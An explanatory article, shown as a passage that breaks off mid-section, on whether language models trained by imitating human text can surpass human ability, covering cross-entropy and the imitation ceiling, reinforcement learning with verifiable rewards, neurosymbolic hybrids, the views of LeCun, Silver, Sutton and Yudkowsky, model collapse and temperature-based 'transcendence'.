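# Can language models trained on human text reach superintelligence, and do they need symbolic components?

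## Language models, superintelligence and hybrid systems

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict text that people wrote. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. As these models have improved, debate has grown over whether a system that starts by imitating human writing can become far more capable than any human, or whether it needs different components, such as logic engines and planners that follow explicit rules. People on both sides often use the same words for different things. "Language model" can mean a text predictor alone or a product that runs code and sends its proofs to a checker, and "beyond human" can mean winning at chess or outdoing scientists in every field.

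### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that the writer actually used and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over a whole text x₁, x₂, …, x_T the penalty adds up to

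L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

and an algorithm called gradient descent keeps adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, in whatever direction lowers L. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about language models, puts the training text of a typical one at about 20 trillion tokens, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report.

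This process produces the base model, and much of the later argument about it follows from the formula for L. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often human writers continue a passage in each possible way. If seven in ten writers get a question wrong, and the passage gives no clue which kind of writer produced it, the best possible predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. L does not favour correct answers where the writers were wrong. This is the basis for the idea of an imitation ceiling, a claimed limit at the ability of the people who produced the text. Whether pure prediction has this limit is debatable, if only because no single writer knows what all of them know together.

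Developers then train the base model further. They usually begin with example conversations, which is still imitation, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward makes the better ones more likely. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a maths problem with a known answer. A program checks each final answer and finds that three are right. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in those three solutions and lowers it for the other thirteen. The arithmetic is similar to that of pretraining, which also adjusts log-probabilities, but the model now trains on its own text, and the reward sets the direction and size of each adjustment. If all sixteen attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem under this simple scheme. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates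 abilities or only brings out those the base model already had.

Whether training can take a language model beyond human ability depends a good deal on where the reward comes from. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and developers turn their preferences into a score, so answers can score higher only if raters recognise them as better. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite for a program, a known answer, or a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a small program can verify every step of a mathematical proof. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it.

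When somebody uses a current model, it writes out long stretches of working before it answers, often thousands of tokens. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can use the working as a scratchpad to try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers can also sample many attempts and pick among them, which is a simple form of search. With tool use, the model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out (a web search, a calculation, a run of a Python program), and the result is added to the text that the model continues from. None of this alters the parameters, which stay frozen after training. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a news feature in Transformer, discusses at some length how this differs from human learning.

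### Superintelligence and superhuman skill

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Such an intellect could be one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue, so a hybrid system with symbolic components would qualify as readily as a pure neural network. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

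Superhuman skill is much narrower than superintelligence. It means being better than the best people at one task, and chess has long been the standard example. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not count as superintelligent because it was smart only at chess and was not vastly better than the best humans even there. Chess engines have since become vastly better than the best humans. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, started two games against the free engine Stockfish with a one-pawn advantage, and he drew one and lost the other. Later versions of Stockfish are far stronger, but it still cannot write a letter or read an X-ray, and getting better at chess would not change that.

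*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar than Bostrom does. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason that Bostrom excluded Deep Blue. Bostrom mentions organisations to say that they are not superintelligences, while the report uses them as the standard that a superintelligence must exceed. Bostrom's bar is high enough for the argument about language models, since the firmest sceptics deny that such models will reach even the human level across the board.

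"Human level" can also mean different things. Genewein and colleagues use it to mean the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They note that current models already exceed people in many respects but are not general enough to meet that standard.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Symbolic AI is an older alternative to neural networks. A symbolic program applies fixed, human-readable rules to explicit symbols. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosis. Transformer points out that the program left out anything the doctors could not put into words. Neural networks learn such unspoken knowledge from examples, but they don't guarantee that their answers follow logically from any premises.

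A neurosymbolic system combines a learned neural network with a symbolic component. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives reasons for using both. Symbolic methods reason soundly, but they fail when information is incomplete and require an unmanageable amount of computation in complex, open-ended settings. Neural methods can handle noisy, partial data but often lack explicit reasoning that a person could inspect.

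Sudoku is a simple example of the division of labour. A neural network proposes a completed grid, and a program of perhaps twenty lines checks that every row, column and box contains each digit once. If the grid fails, the program sends it back. Although the network can make mistakes and the program has no method for solving Sudoku, no wrong grid gets through as long as the checker's rules are correct and complete. If the programmer forgets the rule about boxes, the checker will accept grids that are not Sudoku solutions. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a system can provably satisfy a formal specification and still fail to do what its user wanted.

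How far the word reaches is a matter of dispute. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, report that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and they propose one for the strict sense, in which logic and network take part in a single calculation. In the simplest case it is a sum over every possible state of affairs ω:

F = Σ l(ω) · b(ω)

Here l(ω) is 1 if ω satisfies a logical rule and 0 if it does not, and b(ω) is the probability that a neural network gives to ω. Their example is a camera in a mathematics department and the rule that anybody who is happy has coffee or a new publication. Suppose that, for one picture, the network gives happiness a probability of 0.8, coffee 0.5 and a new publication 0.2, and treats the three as independent. Of the eight possible combinations, only happiness with neither coffee nor a new publication breaks the rule. Its probability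 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the rule holds with probability 0.68.

Much looser arrangements go by the same name. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, includes AlphaGo, in which neural networks guide a search through possible moves. Stockfish is also a hybrid by this broad definition, because it uses a hand-programmed search to explore moves and a neural network to evaluate positions. So is a language model that uses Lean to check its proofs.

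### Four versions of the question

The question of whether language models can reach superintelligence contains four separate questions, and a person can answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

1. Can a model that only imitates human text pass the human level? This is a question about base models and about the penalty L.
2. Can a model pass it that has also gone through reinforcement learning, and that then answers without outside help? A yes would not show that symbolic parts are dispensable, because the reward may have come from a symbolic checker during training.
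3. Can a model pass it that also uses search, tools and checkers while it works? Here a yes would suit two camps at once. One would say that language models had done it, and the other that language models had needed symbolic help to do it.
4. Is a different kind of system needed? People who say yes may want quite different things, and a tighter union of networks and logic is only one of them.

Each of the first three has a narrow form, about single tasks such as chess or theorem proving, and a broad form, about practically every field. Evidence for the narrow form is much easier to find.

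The best-known sceptic is LeCun, who said before he left Meta that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He argues partly that text provides too little information. Kiến Thức reports an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone, compared with some 60 terabytes of text for a typical model. LeCun wants "world models", networks that learn from sights and sounds how actions lead to consequences, rather than symbolic logic. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both leading figures in reinforcement learning, think the limit is human data itself and want systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Among neurosymbolic researchers, Marra and colleagues point to solvers that handle logical problems with millions of variables, which no human can do, and suggest building that capacity into neural models. They also hold that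 symbolic tools are already central to the leading language models, both as aids when the models are used and as a source of training signal, so their disagreement with the developers is partly about terminology.

Many of the people who build the models take the opposite view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, finds no principled argument for why progress should stop at the level of the most capable humans. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, and expect that data generated by systems acting in simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage of good human text. Both documents come from a company with a large stake in the answer, and neither claims that pretraining alone would be enough. Opinion inside the company also varies. According to The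 Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, in May 2026 co-founder Demis Hassabis called human-level general AI possible within five years, while Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on the company's Gemini models, said that learning from experience and producing real breakthroughs were still missing.

The question has become more pressing during 2026. In January, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) described LeCun's doubts about scaling as more or less the consensus. Since then, AI systems have produced work on open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean. Such results come from models trained well beyond imitation, and many involved a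 symbolic checker. They are therefore evidence of what reinforcement learning and checkers can add, but very little evidence of what a base model could do alone.

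## The view that imitating human data sets a limit

Language models owe most of what they know to text that people wrote, and several prominent researchers think this also limits what the models can become. Their arguments differ, but the strongest version that draws on all of them goes like this:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write. A perfect base model would therefore write what people write, mistakes included, and in the same proportions.
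2. The discoveries that would make a system superintelligent are not in human text, because nobody has made them yet.
3. More data of the same kind will not help. The supply of human text is finite, and a model that trains on its own writing learns nothing new about the world.
4. Human ratings do not remove the limit, since raters cannot reward an idea whose merit they fail to see.
5. To go far beyond people, a system therefore needs something other than human opinion to correct it, such as the measured results of its own actions.

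### The mathematics of imitation

The claim about matching human text follows from the penalty that pretraining minimises. Take a single passage, and let p(x) be the share of human writers who would continue it with token x and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy of the human writing. It measures how unpredictable that writing is, and training cannot change it. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], is the divergence of the model from the writers. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so training can lower the penalty only by moving the model towards the human distribution.

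In the earlier example, seven in ten writers get the question wrong. The entropy of their answers is 0.61, which is also the average penalty for a model that copies their proportions. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a higher average penalty of 0.7 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 1.64. Pretraining would therefore push this more accurate model towards giving the wrong answer seven times in ten.

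The formula applies to each passage separately, so the limit for a base model is closer to the best writers than to the average one. If a question appears in a specialist textbook, for example, a perfect predictor would answer as specialists do. But a correct answer that no writer would give in that context still gets a probability close to zero.

Long tasks add a second difficulty. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed a learner that copies an expert's decisions over T steps. Suppose that it errs with probability e per step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into, and that a bad step costs at most 1. One slip can take the learner somewhere the expert never went. A car that learned from good drivers, for example, has seen few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road. In the worst case every later step goes wrong too,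 and the bound is

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10. If errors did not compound, it would be eT, or 0.1.

LeCun has long used a similar calculation to argue against language models. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of T tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^T. For e = 0.001, that is about 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. Both calculations rest on pessimistic assumptions about recovery, and current models often do recover from mistakes in their working. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, so it gets practice in situations that the expert's data leave out. The Ross and Bagnell bound is a good reason to expect a model trained only by imitation to fall short of people on long tasks, but it does not show that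 a model with further training can't surpass them.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo, and Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on the foundations of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot, on its own, produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Their main reason is that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand.

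Silver and Sutton also object to human ratings, because an expert who scores a model's advice before anyone has tried it can only give an opinion. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. People can still provide these, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, rather than judging the recipe on paper. For a fitness assistant, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a single reward that suits the user's goal, and the network would be corrected over time based on how satisfied the user is.

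The agents they describe would also learn continuously for months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. These agents would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment, and would use a world model to plan.

Silver illustrates the need for contact with the world by imagining a language model in a society where everybody thinks the earth is flat. He argues that the model would keep believing this, however much it improved in other ways, unless it could test the idea for itself. The essay also gives a historical version, in which an agent that learned from the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

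Silver and Sutton's essay is more moderate than its reputation. It argues against training models only on imitation and human ratings, but it allows for starting with a language model. They say the change they want may already have begun in language models, and they think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation for it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rewarded a model for solving problems without showing it how.

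The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver has since left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, and that he sees language models as fundamentally limited because developers build them on human knowledge. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by his investor Sequoia Capital, describes a system that starts with no pretraining and no human data. It would rediscover language, mathematics and science before going beyond them.

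It is hard to see how a system that learns without human text would acquire broad abilities. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games, but the rules of Go and chess gave it a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton say that systems of that generation never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that human text filled the gap. Ineffable proposes to make that move without the text. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised a $1.1 billion seed round at a valuation of $5 billion. Google Cloud will supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). As far as is publicly known, the company has not yet demonstrated a system that would test the idea.

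### Sutton's objection to starting from a language model

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubts that a language model is even a sensible starting point. He argues that a language model predicts what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen. He also thinks that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Without such a standard, he says, it makes no sense to treat pretraining as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at a truth that one can later check. The model also does not learn when a user responds unexpectedly.

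Patel replied that a network that predicts trillions of tokens would seem to need a good model of the world they describe. He added that models already switch approaches within a single answer when one fails, and that a model that performs at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have had the goal of solving the problems, even if pretraining lacked one.

Sutton's argument about world models distinguishes too sharply between what people say and what happens. Human text contains many records of what happened, such as laboratory results, weather logs and chess moves. Knowing what an instrument would have shown helps a model predict the next entry in a table of measurements. But pretraining tests such knowledge only where somebody recorded the outcome, and it does not let the model choose the next experiment.

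In his answer about the Olympiad, Sutton conceded to Patel that mathematics is different, because it is about working out the consequences of assumptions, much like planning, and a model can be given the goal of finding a proof. In his view, the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. So even impressive proofs by language models do not refute the position he held in 2025. A comparable run of discoveries in an experimental science would be much harder to reconcile with it.

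Sutton agreed that starting from a language model and then adding experience is not bad in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. He said this had always happened, but that he was speculating about why. AlphaProof doesn't fit that history well, since it began with human proofs and did very well.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton sees infants trying things out, and denies that imitation is a basic process of animal learning. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small layer on top of trial and error. Even if he is right, that layer matters a good deal here, because science and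 technology depend on it and a superintelligence would have to outdo humans at both.

Sutton put the point more strongly in June 2026, arguing that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). This is a fair description of a base model on its own, but it applies much less clearly to a model that can send its work to a proof checker, as Sutton's own exception for mathematics suggests.

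In July 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*. Ordinary training uses mixed batches of stored data, partly because a network trained only on its latest experience tends to lose older skills, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

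The planned design is called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. 钟 (2026), in the Chinese trade-press article *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, explains that an option is an action that extends over time. An example would be walking to the shops, as opposed to moving one foot. The agent learns to predict what its options lead to and uses those predictions to make long-range plans.

Oak's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes the 20-watt agent as something the lab hopes to create one day. Some earlier evidence supports the underlying method. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn over thousands of successive image-recognition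 tasks, but networks kept learning when the algorithm repeatedly reset a few little-used units. This makes continual learning look feasible, but it is a long way from an agent that rivals a language model at any task people use one for.

### Byrnes and LeCun on what imitation leaves out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, distinguishes copying what a learner produces from having the learner's ability to learn. Humans once had no books to imitate, and over many generations they created language, farming and mathematics. Byrnes thinks this open-ended process is what matters, and doubts that a model can acquire it through imitative learning. When a person spends five years founding a new branch of mathematics, their brain changes throughout, and the later work depends on those changes. A network with frozen parameters would have to reproduce the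 effect of those five years of learning inside its working text.

It is unclear whether that is impossible or only difficult. Models can pick up new methods from material they are given and keep notes, and developers can retrain them on what they have found. Byrnes's argument is stronger for long projects that require many new concepts, each built on the last, than for problems a model can finish in one session.

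LeCun's main complaint is that most of what a child knows about objects, weight and balance never appears in text, because nobody needs to write it down. He doubts that a system without such knowledge can plan sensibly in the physical world. He would train networks on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, since details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. The networks would then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

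Sutton and LeCun both want world models, but they would build them differently. Sutton's agent learns mainly by acting, while LeCun's networks would learn mostly from video. Video is also fixed data that somebody else recorded, so LeCun does not object to fixed data as such.

LeCun's approach has produced small-scale results. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta paper he co-wrote, describes a network trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could plan movements for robot arms to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, even in laboratories that were not in its training data. This supports LeCun's view that a network can learn usable physics from video. It does not show that language models cannot learn it, and developers now train many of them on images and video as well.

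### The supply of human text

Villalobos and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2022 that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their estimate, putting the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and predicting that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…*, which covers Sutton's podcast of August 2026, still uses those figures. The stock is about fifteen times the 20 trillion tokens that LeCun gives for a typical model.

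Developers already treat good text as scarce. The Next Web reports that some buy second-hand books and cut them up to get writing from before 2022, when machine-written text was still rare. It also reports that Chinese companies are running short of Chinese-language text sooner than others are running short of text in their own languages.

However, a shortage of human text is a weaker objection than the mathematical one. More text brings the model's distribution q closer to the human distribution p, but doesn't change p. A model that already imitated p perfectly would gain nothing from unlimited text, and a limited supply only makes perfect imitation harder to reach. The shortage is mainly a reason to expect slower gains from pretraining.

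The industry's usual remedy is synthetic data, training text that models write. Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion, according to The Next Web. Sutton calls the approach "a big mistake". He says that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds, and that a simulator will always leave out most of the world because the world is so much larger. Somebody also has to decide what to generate, so the data still depends on human judgement.

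### Model collapse

A more technical worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models degrade when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024. The cross-entropy formula shows why we should not expect such training to improve a model. The target is now the previous model's distribution instead of the human one, so the loss is lowest when the new model reproduces that distribution exactly.

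In practice the student does worse, because it trains on only a sample. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words, and the teacher generates a sample of a thousand words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a student that only counts words will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Rare words and unusual facts disappear first, and the text grows more uniform.

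Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that model collapse depends on discarding the human data. In a simple linear model, the error after n generations is n times the original error if each new synthetic data set replaces the last. If the synthetic data are instead added to the original data, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is about 1.55 times the original, compared with ten times when the data are replaced. Their experiments with language models showed a similar pattern.

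Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so collapse is avoidable. Even when they keep it, though, the error in the linear model rises a little instead of falling. To gain from synthetic data, a developer needs information that the model did not have. A test suite supplies such information by keeping the programs that work and deleting the rest. The claim that a model's own writing cannot teach it anything new is therefore wrong in mathematics and code when a checker selects what it trains on. The claim is more plausible for subjects without such a checker, and The Next Web makes much the same point about Sutton's objections.

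### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the premise that human text does not contain the discoveries a superintelligence would need. This is literally true of discoveries nobody has made yet, but the conclusion requires the stronger claim that a system could not work them out from existing text. The cross-entropy formula does not establish that claim. It describes how a perfect predictor would continue human text, but a developer can also use a predictor in other ways, such as generating ten thousand attempts and keeping the best.

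Silver's flat-earth society shows the difficulty. Its libraries might well have contained reports that the earth casts a round shadow on the moon during an eclipse and that travellers see different stars farther south. Aristotle used both observations to argue that the earth is a sphere. A careful reader could have combined them to overturn the consensus without running any new experiments, even if every author in the libraries believed the earth was flat.

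Other discoveries fit Silver's view much better. Reading alone probably could not have produced quantum theory in 1880, because physicists had not yet made the precise measurements of radiation from hot bodies that led Max Planck to it in 1900. How far a model can get on human text therefore depends on how many of the remaining discoveries can be worked out without new measurements, as the round earth could. Their share is probably highest in mathematics, where proofs need no measurements, and lowest in fields where progress requires new experiments.

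## The view that a model can surpass the people it learned from

People who reject the imitation ceiling accept the cross-entropy formula. They argue that p, the distribution a perfect predictor would match, describes human text rather than human ability. Human text depends on the weather, football results and laboratory readings as well as on what the writers know, so predicting it well can require knowledge the writers never had.

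### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), whose title refers to OpenAI's series of language models. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's creator could multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right reaches 8,633 first, so it has to find the factors to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but no known method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to manage it, so the example shows only that a text can be much harder to predict than to write.

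Medical records are a more realistic case. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a hypothetical report that describes a confused, trembling patient and then states the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor copies that level from the laboratory result, but the model has to predict it. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the result is normal, its penalty is 1.61. Over many thousands of reports, the model can lower its average penalty by getting better at predicting laboratory results from symptoms. The penalty does not limit this improvement to the skill of the doctors who wrote the reports. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* extends the example to a new disease whose course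 the doctors record faithfully but do not understand at all.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the same website, gives a historical version of the argument. Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws that govern them. Suppose a model must predict Brahe's next entry for Mars, to the nearest degree. If it can narrow the position down to ten equally likely degrees, its penalty is 2.3 per entry. For a model that has inferred the orbit, the penalty is almost zero. Pretraining on Brahe's journal would therefore favour a model with more knowledge of astronomy than Brahe had.

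These examples refute the simplest argument for a ceiling, that a model has no use for abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked. They do not show that training will produce such abilities. In the discussion below his post, Yudkowsky said that he was answering only that simple argument. One commenter objected that a perfect predictor would also have to break RSA encryption, which nobody expects of a language model, so we can learn little about the networks developers can build from how a perfect predictor would behave. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that training on human text is enough to surpass people in principle, but that nobody knows whether language models will do so in practice.

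Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment very close to the Brahe example. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to predict the positions of simulated planets moving around a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at points along its path. A model that had worked out Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to predict the force at other points, but this one predicted it badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

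The model may have learned something beyond Brahe. Kepler, too, could predict orbits from their geometry without knowing about forces, and training on this data never rewarded the model for going further. But the experiment does show that a model can predict accurately without gaining an understanding that carries over to new problems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why. It notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data, and it studies the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to learn when the data fit several.

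### Why good predictors can be poor performers

Language models passed humans at predicting text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters also beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of the gap may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens.

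Though superhuman at the training task, the same models were far worse than people at tasks people cared about, such as answering questions and writing programs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' advantage may come partly from their broader general knowledge, and points out that a system can predict very well and still plan badly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that ChatGPT, while writing commentary on a chess game, might say the queen has been captured when it has not, and then continue as if this were true. This is another case of compounding errors, because predicting a human commentator's next word gives a model little practice at recovering from its own false statements.

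A model that has learned something no person knows may still not use it when asked a question. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, considers a model that has learned a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If the prompt is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June, the most likely continuation is the answer a person would give, with a person's errors. If the prompt reads like an observer's log and breaks off just before the position, the most likely continuation is where Venus will actually be. To make such a model useful, somebody has to know which prompt to use, or train the model to answer questions with its best prediction instead of the typical human reply.

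Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* offers a different reply to people who call language models mere predictors. It argues that human brains are also, at one level, predictors of the next sensation, and nobody takes this to show that people can only predict. This is a fair reason not to infer a system's limits from its training task. But brains also learn from the results of their own actions, so the comparison also supports Silver and Sutton, who want to add that kind of learning to AI.

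### Pooling what many people know

A second argument is that a language model learns from millions of authors, who together know vastly more than any one of them. Cunningham describes several ways a model could benefit from this, and the simplest is specialisation. People write mostly about what they know, so the typical text about water comes from somebody who knows about water. Suppose that a hydrologist answers 90% of questions about water correctly and 50% of questions about insects, while an entomologist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, both specialists score 70%, while a model that answers every question like the relevant specialist scores 90%.

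This depends on who writes the most about a subject. Cunningham thinks the people who write the most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate, in which case the model learns from the wrong specialists.

Another benefit comes from averaging. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 102-kilogram parcel, and they say 90, 100 and 125. Their squared errors are 144, 4 and 529, an average of about 226. The average of their guesses is 105, which has a squared error of only 9. This is much lower than the average error of the individual guesses, but still higher than the error of the best guess, 100.

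Cunningham therefore distinguishes several meanings of "better than humans." A model might beat the average person, the average of everybody's answers, or the best individual over a whole set of questions. The most demanding standard is to beat whoever is best at each question. The model in the water and insects example beats both specialists on the whole test but only equals the hydrologist on water. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the weaker standards, but that meeting the most demanding one would require something more, such as combining what different people know into an answer that none of them had.

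Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is closer to the demanding standard, since it requires being much smarter than the best people in practically every field. A model that matched the leading specialist in every subject would be more capable overall than anybody alive, and very useful, but it would not meet that definition. Pooling by specialisation gives a model breadth, but it is much less clear that it produces better answers in any field than the best practitioners could.

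### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the clearest mathematical account of how an imitator can beat its teachers. By transcendence they mean that a model trained only to imitate a group of experts earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They begin with a result that goes the other way. Suppose that k experts are equally likely to have written the answer to any question x, and that expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A perfect predictor then learns the average of the experts:

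f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

If the model picks its answers with these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. A model trained on three players who find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time would find it 40% of the time, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

Developers can solve this by changing how the model picks its answers. They set a number called the temperature, τ, and the model then chooses each answer with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the answers that were already more likely. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely answer. That is the answer the experts give most often,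 so this amounts to letting them vote.

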